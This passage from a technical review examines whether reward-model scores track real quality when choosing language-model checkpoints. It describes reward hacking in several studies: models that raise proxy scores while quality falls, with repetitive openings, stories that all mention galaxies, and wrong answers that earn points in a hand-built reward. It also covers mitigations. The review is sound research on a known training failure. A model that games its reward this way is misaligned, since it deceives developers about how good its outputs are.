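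Suppose a share $p$ of the models had only SFT, and that the two groups' averages are $d$ standard deviations apart on both score and accuracy, measured by the spread within a group. A correlation of $r_w$ within each group then gives an overall correlation of

$$r = \frac{r_w + k}{1 + k}, \qquad k = p(1-p)d^2$$

With $p = 0.3$ and an overall correlation of 0.75, the correlation within each group is 0.70 if $d = 1$, 0.54 if $d = 2$ and 0.28 if $d = 3$.

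Qi and colleagues report only the overall correlations, so their results don't show whether the correlation holds among models at the same stage. The SFT-only models were trained for 1 to 32 epochs on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and this wide variation makes a very large $d$ less likely. I would guess that a moderate correlation remains, but I would not quote 0.84 as the figure for models at one stage.

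Broken models may also have raised the correlation. Models trained with reinforcement learning on 350,000 or 400,000 examples wrote answers that ran past their length limit, and their accuracy dropped sharply. The team says it included all variants built on the base. If the broken ones also scored badly, a few of them could have had this effect, as three deliberately weakened reward models did in Malik and colleagues' experiments. A developer doesn't need a preference model to spot a model that doesn't finish its answers.

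Validation perplexity is also a weak baseline, as it was for InstructGPT. A crude rule such as "prefer models that have had reinforcement learning", or ranking models by average answer length, would be a more demanding one.

The choice of accuracy measure matters too. As reinforcement learning continued, the share of correct answers among the 16 kept rising, but beyond four epochs the number of problems the models solved at least once in 16 attempts fell substantially. The average score over all 16 answers probably follows the share that are correct. A developer who wants a starting point for further reinforcement learning may care more about whether the model can solve a problem at all, and the team didn't report how well average scores correlate with that.

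Finally, each of the 40 models comes from the end of its own training run, with a complete learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues avoided intermediate checkpoints because they can perform worse than finished models trained on the same number of tokens. They compared two models pre-trained on 40 billion tokens, one taken partway through a 160-billion-token run and the other from a run of exactly 40 billion. After SFT, the intermediate checkpoint solved 9.4% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts, and the finished model solved 18.0%. So a result for finished models may not hold for the checkpoints of one run.

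### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Studies that use human preference as the criterion can cover a wider range of models, because Chatbot Arena has already rated them. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score 24 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each model's average score with its Elo rating. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

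Average score correlated strongly and positively with Elo for all five reward models. This is good evidence that average scores can rank a varied collection of models by popularity, but it doesn't show whether the popular answers are correct.

Some models scored far too high, most notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. This is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers trained further with SimPO, a preference-training method similar to DPO. Zhu and colleagues call this error "model preference bias", meaning that a reward model scores everything a particular model writes higher than people's votes justify.

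AlpacaEval's own leaderboard, where a language model acts as the judge, has the same problem, but the correlation between win rate and Elo reveals little of it. The SimPO model has the highest win rate, 72.4%, but ranks only ninth by Elo. GPT-4o, which has the highest Elo rating, has a win rate of 57.5%. A developer who chose the model with the highest win rate would therefore lose 69 Elo points. Yet win rate and Elo correlate at 0.88 across all 24 models, and removing the SimPO model raises the correlation only to 0.95. Among the eight models with the highest Elo ratings, which are within 38 points of one another, the correlation is only 0.52, as expected from range restriction.

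Zhu and colleagues measure the bias by comparing two win rates. $P$ is the share of votes one model should win against another according to Elo, and $\hat P$ is the share it wins according to the reward model's scores. Their "mismatch degree" is

$$\left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|$$

Based on Elo ratings, the SimPO model should win about 42% of votes against GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table is calculated from the published mismatch degrees, on the assumption that every reward model erred in the SimPO model's favour.

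| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Implied win rate for the SimPO model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 79 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 74 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 73 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 71 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 51 |

In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues used the Skywork model at the top of this table. None of their language models had been trained on preferences, so this bias was unlikely to appear in their results. A developer who follows their example but scores preference-trained checkpoints would be using the scorer outside the conditions in which it worked.

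The bias seems to come from the preference training, not from Gemma. Before SimPO, the same Gemma model had a mismatch degree of only 0.155 against GPT-4o-mini under Skywork's scores. Zhu and colleagues also scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, most of which have no Elo rating. The 60 with the highest average scores included many preference-trained models with around 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models that lead Chatbot Arena. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared training methods or data gave these models habits that the reward models score highly. Scores may therefore overrate a preference-trained checkpoint relative to an SFT one.

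The size of the bias depends on the kind of prompt. With Skywork's scores, the mismatch degree between the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini was 0.894 on factual questions, 0.736 on code and 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning. If people voted for the SimPO model 42% of the time in every category, it would win 94% of the factual comparisons by Skywork's scores but only 61% of those on mathematics and reasoning. These percentages are rough because people may well rate the two models differently by subject.

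Part of the bias is visible in the text. In the pairs that Skywork scored, emoji appeared 2.38 times as often in the higher-scoring answers as in the lower-scoring ones, while length hardly differed. Zhu and colleagues think that most of the relevant habits are too subtle to list, so they correct for the total effect. They add a constant to all of the overrated model's scores, chosen so that the win rate matches the one implied by Elo. They then use the corrected scores to relabel the pairs and retrain the reward model.

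Retraining lowered the mismatch degree for the SimPO model from 0.639 to 0.03. It also brought the scores of two models that the team hadn't used for the correction closer to their Elo ratings. That matters because a new checkpoint has no Elo rating from which to calculate a constant. But the emoji ratio fell to 0.61, so the retrained model may now penalize emoji. Training on 55,000 real Arena votes worked less well, leaving the mismatch degree at 0.459 and lowering accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 60.4%.

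Some language models used as judges showed the same bias. Based on Elo ratings, DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of comparisons with the SimPO model. Skywork-Critic, a judge trained on preferences, gave it 34%, while two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, gave it 76% and 78%. DeepSeek developed both R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which might have raised R1's figure, but that wouldn't explain Qwen3-8B's.

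### A proprietary and a public reward model

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has both preference and accuracy data for the same 18 models, so average scores can be tested against both. The models range from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered several hundred open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena and, in three of the four domains, a separate set of benchmark questions with checkable answers.

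Two reward models scored the open-ended answers. The company that runs Chatbot Arena developed one, a private 32-billion-parameter model trained on over five million human comparisons. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. Each cell of the table gives the private model's result first and the public model's second. The middle column gives pairwise accuracy, and the last two give the Spearman correlation between the ranking of the 18 models by average score and their ranking by each criterion.

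| Domain (number of human-labelled pairs) | Agrees with the human winner (%) | Correlation with Arena ranking | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (195) | 73.9 / 57.3 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.20 |
| Mathematics (120) | 87.5 / 70.8 | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Other expert knowledge (200) | 71.5 / 65.5 | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| Everyday requests (376) | 74.2 / 59.6 | – | – |

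The proprietary preference model's average scores rank the 18 models much as people do. They also agree fairly well with benchmark accuracy, but less so in mathematics, even though the preference model predicts human winners best there. Human preference itself seems to limit the agreement with accuracy. The Arena ranking correlates with the ranking by benchmark accuracy at 0.76 in coding, 0.68 in mathematics and 0.70 for other expert knowledge, and a preference model that reproduced the Arena ranking perfectly would have these same correlations.

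The public model does much worse. On coding, the 95% confidence interval for its pairwise accuracy is about 50% to 64%, so it may be no better than chance. None of its correlations with benchmark accuracy reaches about 0.47, the threshold for statistical significance with 18 models.

These results look hard to reconcile with *EvoLM*, in which an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did well. Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on the same answers that they scored, while Li and colleagues scored answers to Arena prompts and measured accuracy on other questions, such as AIME problems. That mismatch should lower the correlation, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the proprietary model did far better on the same answers. A more likely reason is the strength of the models being judged. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can probably recognise many of the errors of a 1-billion-parameter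 language model but may miss those of GPT-5.5.

A developer who relies on a public reward model should therefore test it on answers from models about as strong as those they intend to compare. Pairwise accuracy alone isn't enough, because the public model was more accurate on other expert knowledge than on coding, yet its ranking agreed less well with the Arena ranking on other expert knowledge. Checking whether it can put a few models of known quality in order would be more informative. Readers should also discount the proprietary model's advantage somewhat, since its training data presumably include votes from Chatbot Arena, the source of the test prompts. Several of the authors work for the company, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiment, a limit the authors acknowledge.

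Li and colleagues also tested whether the scores add anything to benchmark results. They fitted a single statistical model in which each language model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and each question $q$ has a difficulty $b_q$ and a sharpness $a_q$, which controls how quickly the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_q(\theta_i - b_q)\big)$$

Benchmark results and differences in reward-model scores both influence the estimated abilities. The next table compares the resulting rankings with the Arena ranking.

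| Data used | Coding | Mathematics | Other expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| With the public model's scores | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| With the proprietary model's scores | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Adding the public model's scores made almost no difference, so a developer who already has benchmark results would learn little from those scores about which models people prefer. For everyday requests, which have no benchmark results, the rankings based on the two reward models correlated at only 0.25, so two developers using different reward models could easily choose different language models.

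### Ranking models without preferences

Models can also be ranked without human comparisons or generated answers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a written solution through each candidate model and record how well the model predicts each token. They judge the rankings against the models' verifiable accuracy on six hard benchmarks covering mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming.

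At each token they calculate ten quantities, such as the probability the candidate gave to the correct token, or whether its top prediction was right. They average each quantity over the solution in eight ways that give some tokens more weight, for instance rare ones. This gives 80 metrics, each of the form

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the quantity at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. The metric that their procedure chose most often is the share of correct top predictions, with more weight on rare tokens. Take the bakery solution "14 × 12 = 168", and suppose the equals sign has a weight of 0.2 and "168" a weight of 0.9. On those two tokens, a candidate that predicts only the equals sign scores 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, and one that predicts only "168" scores 0.82.

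Three strong open-weight models wrote the solutions, and the team kept the incorrect ones to imitate imperfect experts. The team compared 18 reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each trial, they chose a metric or combination of metrics using four benchmarks and about 60% of the models, then tested that choice on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models.

| Method | Average Spearman correlation with accuracy |
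|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, a weighted loss on expert solutions | 0.33 |
| One token-level metric | 0.54 |
| Three metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 metrics combined | 0.81 |

The single metric's 0.54 is close to the proprietary preference model's result for mathematics in *DualEval* and higher than the public model's results in every domain. The comparison is loose because the models and benchmarks differ, and Patel and colleagues didn't test a preference model. Still, a method with no information about preferences can also beat validation loss, so beating it isn't enough to justify a preference-model score.

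The combined metrics are much better, but the team fitted them to accuracy on other benchmarks, using many of the same models. An off-the-shelf reward model lacks that advantage, though a developer with the benchmark results could also recalibrate a preference score against them. Differences in model size may explain part of each of these correlations, including those for loss.

Like validation loss, token-level metrics take little compute, but they require good solutions to the tasks, and they may favour candidates that write like the models that produced those solutions. They also measure how well a candidate follows another model's reasoning, which isn't quite the same as how well it reasons on its own.

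Patel and colleagues also looked at checkpoints from a single run, the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The metrics they selected had an average correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. But they chose metrics that followed a smooth curve over the course of training, so these metrics may partly measure how long the model had been trained.

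## What happens to score and quality during one training run

Training a language model on a preference model's score nearly always raises that score, whether or not the responses get better. To find out whether they do, researchers save checkpoints and evaluate each one with a measure not used in training, such as a larger reward model's score, human ratings or a benchmark.

### A larger reward model in place of people

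For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a team at OpenAI avoided the cost of human ratings by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with PPO to raise a proxy's score, and recorded the gold score during training. A parallel experiment used the proxies for best-of-N selection.

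The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. To describe the curves, the team measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the trained model's own responses, where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives a response and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

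$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for N up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $c$ times that distance, a run keeps a fraction $c(1 - \ln c)$ of the peak gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. This fraction is more than 99% at 1.1 times the peak distance, 89% at 1.5 times, 61% at twice, and zero at about 2.7 times. In these experiments KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Missing the best checkpoint by a little therefore loses almost none of the gain, but keeping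 the last checkpoint of a very long run could lose all of it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes the shape of the curve to the reward model's training data. Early in a run, the language model's responses resemble that data, and those with high scores tend to be good. Strong optimization then pushes the language model towards responses that are rare in the data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

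The gold-model experiments show that a score can keep rising while the quantity it was built to predict falls. The gold labels contained no random noise, and the team could measure the gold score as often as they liked, so neither careless annotators nor too few ratings can explain the decline.

But the experiments can't show where human-judged quality would peak. As in Wen and colleagues' tests, a bias that the proxies share with the gold model never counts as an error. The OpenAI team says the main limitation of its work is the gap between labels and what people want. It also warns that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to people.

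Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the second measure, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to study how the result also depends on the amount of preference data. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, though the gold scores still came from a model.

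### Two preference models from the same annotators

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split human comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. It then trained language models on the first preference model's score and used the second to score the checkpoints. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. Larger preference models were less prone to this divergence.

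The training score and the second measure can diverge without a fall in quality. If one rises from 2 to 3 while the other rises from 2 to 2.5, the later checkpoint is still better on both. Selecting by the training score gives the wrong checkpoint only when the second measure starts to fall.

The second preference model also can't be used to detect errors it shares with the first, such as overrating a confident tone because most annotators like it. The team acknowledges that this makes the experiment inconclusive. They also had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from some runs. The workers found large improvements during training, but their ratings didn't match the win rates that the preference-model scores implied.

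Training can also overshoot on one quality while falling short on another. Early in the project, many models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The team traced this to a difference between the harmlessness and helpfulness judgements in its data. Harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training comparisons, probably because refusing is easy to learn, while helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

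### Counselling replies and short stories

Baldo and colleagues provide the fullest recent record of score and quality within single runs. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on two tasks whose answers no program can check. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. The update then made the responses that scored above their prompt's average more likely.

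In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the preference model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements of such replies. The second instrument was MindEval, in which each checkpoint holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients. In the writing task, the model wrote short stories, and the preference model was trained on readers' choices between stories. The second instrument for this task was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, for which each checkpoint writes 96 stories.

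Both preference-model scores rose steadily, while both benchmark scores rose and then fell. The table also includes runs with Dynalize, the team's method for penalising unwanted behaviours as they appear.

| Run | Benchmark | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Last checkpoint | Preference-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | MindEval (1–6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
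| With penalties | MindEval (1–6) | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Preference model only | EQ-Bench (0–100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | EQ-Bench (0–100) | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the last checkpoint scored 0.32 points below the best one on MindEval and 4.1 points below on EQ-Bench. Choosing by preference-model score would have led to about the same loss in quality, since that score was highest near the end. These gaps are probably slightly too large, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. But the average over the final quarter of the run was also below the peak, by 0.30 points on MindEval and 2.9 on EQ-Bench, so the last checkpoint wasn't an unlucky exception.

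The score would also have misled a developer choosing between the runs. Over the final quarter, stories from the run without penalties scored 1.26 higher. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that readers prefer that run's stories 78% of the time. But those stories scored 4.8 points lower on EQ-Bench.

DeepSeek's developers saw a similar split while training R1, a much larger model.

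### Which qualities fell

MindEval's overall score is the average of five ratings, and they fell by very different amounts.

| Rating | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 0.25 |
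| Communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 0.77 |

Communication quality, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing, accounts for half of the total fall. The other four ratings fell by 0.19 on average. A developer who cared only about clinical accuracy would therefore have lost much less by keeping a late checkpoint than the overall score suggests. With only 50 conversations per checkpoint, a difference of 0.12 might be due to chance.

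The text became more repetitive during the run, which fits the fall in communication quality. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the preference model doesn't score that part. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

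Some changes went beyond phrasing. One user said he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had eaten ice cream. The last checkpoint apparently mistook this for the day they first met. It praised his framing, asked what she had been like on "that first date", and offered him a choice of other topics. The checkpoint trained with penalties asked whether the ice cream place was special to them.

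Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, but a preference model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that the checkpoint opens most of its replies this way. Averaging these separate scores would miss the repetition even if the preference model predicted every individual choice correctly.

EQ-Bench also can't detect repetition across stories, because its judge rates each one separately. The fall of 4.1 points therefore probably understates the loss in quality from giving every reader a galactic story. MindEval can detect repetition within a conversation, but not when the model uses the same opening with every patient.

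Baldo and colleagues ran a third experiment to test whether a preference model would penalise repetition across replies. The counselling model wrote up to four replies in the same conversation, and the preference model scored each one with the earlier replies included in its input. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, while the preference-model score kept rising.

### How far to trust the judges

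Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge. For MindEval, the judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on the five qualities. For EQ-Bench, it rates each story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults that count against the story, and the average becomes a score out of 100. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 to judge both benchmarks and to play MindEval's patients.

The judge's ratings are fallible too, and a fall in them could partly reflect the judge's own biases. For example, the MindEval judge's instructions included guidelines on length, and the replies got longer during training, so some of the fall may come from replies that broke those guidelines.

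Two other language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated the same counselling conversations. Their ratings fell by 0.31 and 0.54 from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 0.32 for GLM 5.2. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to a bias specific to GLM 5.2, although all three models might share a bias. This check did not cover the stories.

Human experts wouldn't be a perfect criterion either. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared rubric. Still, the visible habits support the judges' verdict. Readers don't have to trust GLM 5.2 to think that a model has got worse if it can only write stories about galaxies.

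### Penalties and retraining

Every five steps, Dynalize gives GLM 5.2 a sample of 32 responses with their scores and asks it to find bad habits that the preference model seems to reward. GLM 5.2 describes each habit as a rule that a judge can check on a single response, such as asking several questions at once. A smaller language model then checks every training response against the current list of rules. The reward becomes

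$$r = r_{\text{PM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of rules broken})$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference-model score. The method drops a rule once the sampled responses stop breaking it.

In the counselling run, GLM 5.2 produced 20 rules over the 200 steps. The word "okay" became more common at first, as it had without penalties, until a rule covering it entered the list. At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the run without penalties broke at least one of the 20 rules, and the average reply broke more than four. With penalties, the average reply broke fewer than two.

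The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline smaller. The regret of keeping the last checkpoint fell from 0.32 to 0.12 on MindEval and from 4.1 to 1.6 on EQ-Bench. This evidence is somewhat circular, since GLM 5.2 both wrote the rules and judged the results. On MindEval, the other two judges also favoured the run with penalties, by at least as much as GLM 5.2 did. The evidence for the improvement on the stories comes only from GLM 5.2's judgments. The circularity doesn't affect the decline in the runs without penalties, because GLM 5.2 wasn't used in training them.

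Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling preference model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that broke no rules and a reply to the same prompt that broke at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, retrained the preference model and started a new run. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the preference-model score kept rising, and most of the habits that emerged were new. The two preference models had almost the same pairwise accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%, so this standard test did not reveal the problem in either one.

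Retraining the preference model on fresh comparisons can still improve the result of a run. Anthropic's team compared two preference models trained on equally large sets of comparisons, one containing only responses from early models and the other including responses from later, better-trained ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the second preference model. But Baldo and colleagues' experiment suggests that a single round of fresh comparisons won't make the score safe for choosing late checkpoints.

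### A reward written by hand

Other rewards besides preference models can also rise while quality falls. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Verma's reward was a formula that added points for overlap with the correct answer and for using the retrieved passages, and subtracted them for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

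At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions on average. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302 as responses ran over the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma blames the additive formula, which let a wrong answer earn points for using the retrieved passages. Those points were easier to get than the points for correctness. Verma therefore multiplied every term except correctness by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ is the overlap with the correct answer and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the model then stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

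The reported 6.9-point fall in accuracy may be due to chance. Verma's early evaluations of checkpoints used only about 36 questions from each dataset. If the accuracy figures come from six datasets sampled this way, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points. The later collapse is harder to attribute to chance.

One practical advantage of a hand-built reward is that Verma could record each term separately and see which ones were rising. A preference model combines everything into a single number, so Baldo and colleagues needed another language model to analyze the responses and identify what was being rewarded.

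### Early stopping, KL penalties and ensembles

Early stopping ends the run before quality has fallen far. It doesn't change the relation between score and quality, and a developer can't use the score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality peaks. The developer needs another measure of quality or a limit learned from an earlier run. In OpenAI's gold-model experiments, language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained with the same proxy reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A developer might find the limit on a small model and apply it to a larger one, although two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. Saving checkpoints and choosing among them afterwards achieves the same thing but takes more computation, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the training score.

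A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point. The run then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{PM}}] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the gold-model experiments, this worked much like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, which only made the run settle sooner. The team cautions that this result may depend on their training settings. A weak penalty may do almost nothing. Anthropic's team used $\lambda = 0.001$ with divergences that were usually below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward.

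If the penalty is strong enough to stop the run before the peak, the highest-scoring checkpoint is a good choice. But setting the right strength requires knowing roughly where the peak is. The penalty can also mislead a developer who compares runs by proxy score, because at the same KL divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no higher gold scores.

An ensemble scores each response with several preference models and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or the lowest score. Suppose one of five models adds a 1-point bonus to responses that open with "Okay". Averaging cuts the bonus to 0.2, and taking the lowest score usually removes it. Training on the ensemble then reinforces the habit less, so quality should start to decline later. But if all five models learned the bonus from the same annotators, both methods keep the full bonus.

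An ensemble can reduce errors like the gap Anthropic's team found between its two preference models, because only one of the models made the error. However, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024, cited in Baldo et al.).

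## Trials that choose checkpoints by different rules

The most direct way to test a selection rule is to apply it and other rules to the same saved checkpoints and compare their selections. Since every rule chooses from the same set, differences between the selected checkpoints can't come from differences in training. How much such a trial shows about preference-model scores depends on the criterion it uses and on whether it includes the rule that takes the least work, keeping the last checkpoint.

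### Fifteen epochs of one run

In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 4,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. They saved a checkpoint after each of 15 epochs and compared two rules for choosing one. The first rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The second picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate on 100 held-out instructions, where a language model judges each answer against one by GPT-4 Turbo. They evaluated the chosen checkpoints by their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. All win rates in the table are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

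| Epoch | Validation loss | Held-out win rate (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (lowest loss) | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| 11 (highest held-out win rate) | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 13 | 2.24 | 45.6 | 29.4 |
| 14 | 2.24 | 38.5 | 30.4 |
| 15 (last) | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

Choosing the checkpoint by held-out win rate instead of validation loss raised the AlpacaEval score by 13 points. But the last checkpoint scored higher still, and choosing it requires no held-out instructions or judge. Even picking one of epochs 7 to 15 at random would have given 29.7% on average, practically the same as choosing by held-out win rate.

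The held-out and AlpacaEval win rates correlate at 0.88 across all 15 checkpoints but at only 0.11 across the last nine, a drop that theory predicts from range restriction. The held-out win rate easily separated a barely trained model from a well-trained one, but it was almost no help in choosing among the well-trained ones.

Noise in the held-out win rate is probably the main reason. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run, so the last few checkpoints should be nearly identical, and their validation losses differ by at most 0.01. Yet their held-out win rates range from 38.5% to 45.6%. Epoch 11's win rate of 52.8%, ten points above the next epoch's, looks high by chance.

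A high win rate also didn't imply better reasoning. The selected Mistral checkpoint solved 36.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than the 38.0% that Mistral solved before fine-tuning. Kaur and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model in the same way. Its AlpacaEval win rate was nearly twice that of Meta's instruction-tuned version (42.8% against 22.9%), but it solved only 51.1% of GSM8K, against 76.1% for Meta's version. The team doesn't report the GSM8K accuracy of the 14 rejected Mistral checkpoints, so these results don't show whether the selected checkpoint was more or less accurate than the others.

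### Choosing a checkpoint for preference training

The SFT checkpoint that gives the best answers may not be the best one to train further. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, study this choice for preference training, where the SFT model is both the starting point and the reference against which the training loss measures change. In DPO, the loss for one pair of responses is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

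where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the SFT checkpoint and $\beta$ a constant, often about 0.1.

Suppose the checkpoint gives the rejected response $e^{10}$ times the probability of the preferred one. When training has made the two equally likely, the loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, so there is less pressure to change the model further, even though it still doesn't favour the preferred response. A checkpoint that ranks the pair correctly from the start avoids this problem. Validation loss can't identify such a checkpoint, because it depends only on how closely the model imitates reference answers.

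Li and colleagues report that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often fails when the model will go on to preference training. They propose RewardRank, which estimates, without any training, how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. RewardRank is meant to predict how good the model will be after preference training, whereas a mean preference-model score rates the answers a checkpoint gives now. RewardRank therefore needs evidence of predictive validity.

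The test of RewardRank used the Zephyr recipe, a widely used sequence of SFT followed by DPO. Choosing the SFT checkpoint by RewardRank raised the final model's length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% compared with baseline choices. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 10% to 16.8%, and it is the largest reported, so a developer should expect less.

### When the rule and the criterion share a bias

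In both trials, one measure of preference was used to choose a checkpoint and another to evaluate the choice. The two measures are especially similar in Kaur and colleagues' trial, because the same grader produced both win rates. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the training answers and the answers that the checkpoints had to beat. A checkpoint that imitated GPT-4 Turbo's style more closely could therefore have won more often on both tests without giving better answers.

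To see how much this could matter, write a checkpoint's score under the rule as $s$ and its result on the criterion as $y$:

$$s = q + b + e, \qquad y = q + b + e'$$

Here $q$ is quality, $b$ is a bias that the two measures share, and $e$ and $e'$ are their separate errors. Suppose that $q$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across ten checkpoints, and that $e$ and $e'$ are negligible. The rule and the criterion then always agree, so the measured selection regret is zero. But the chosen checkpoint's quality is on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, while the best checkpoint's is on average 1.54 above it, so the true regret averages 0.45 standard deviations.

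Preference measures share biases of this kind. The reward models that Zhu and colleagues tested overrated the SimPO version of Gemma 2, and so did AlpacaEval's judge. Anyone who used AlpacaEval to check a choice made with one of those reward models could have confirmed a mistake.

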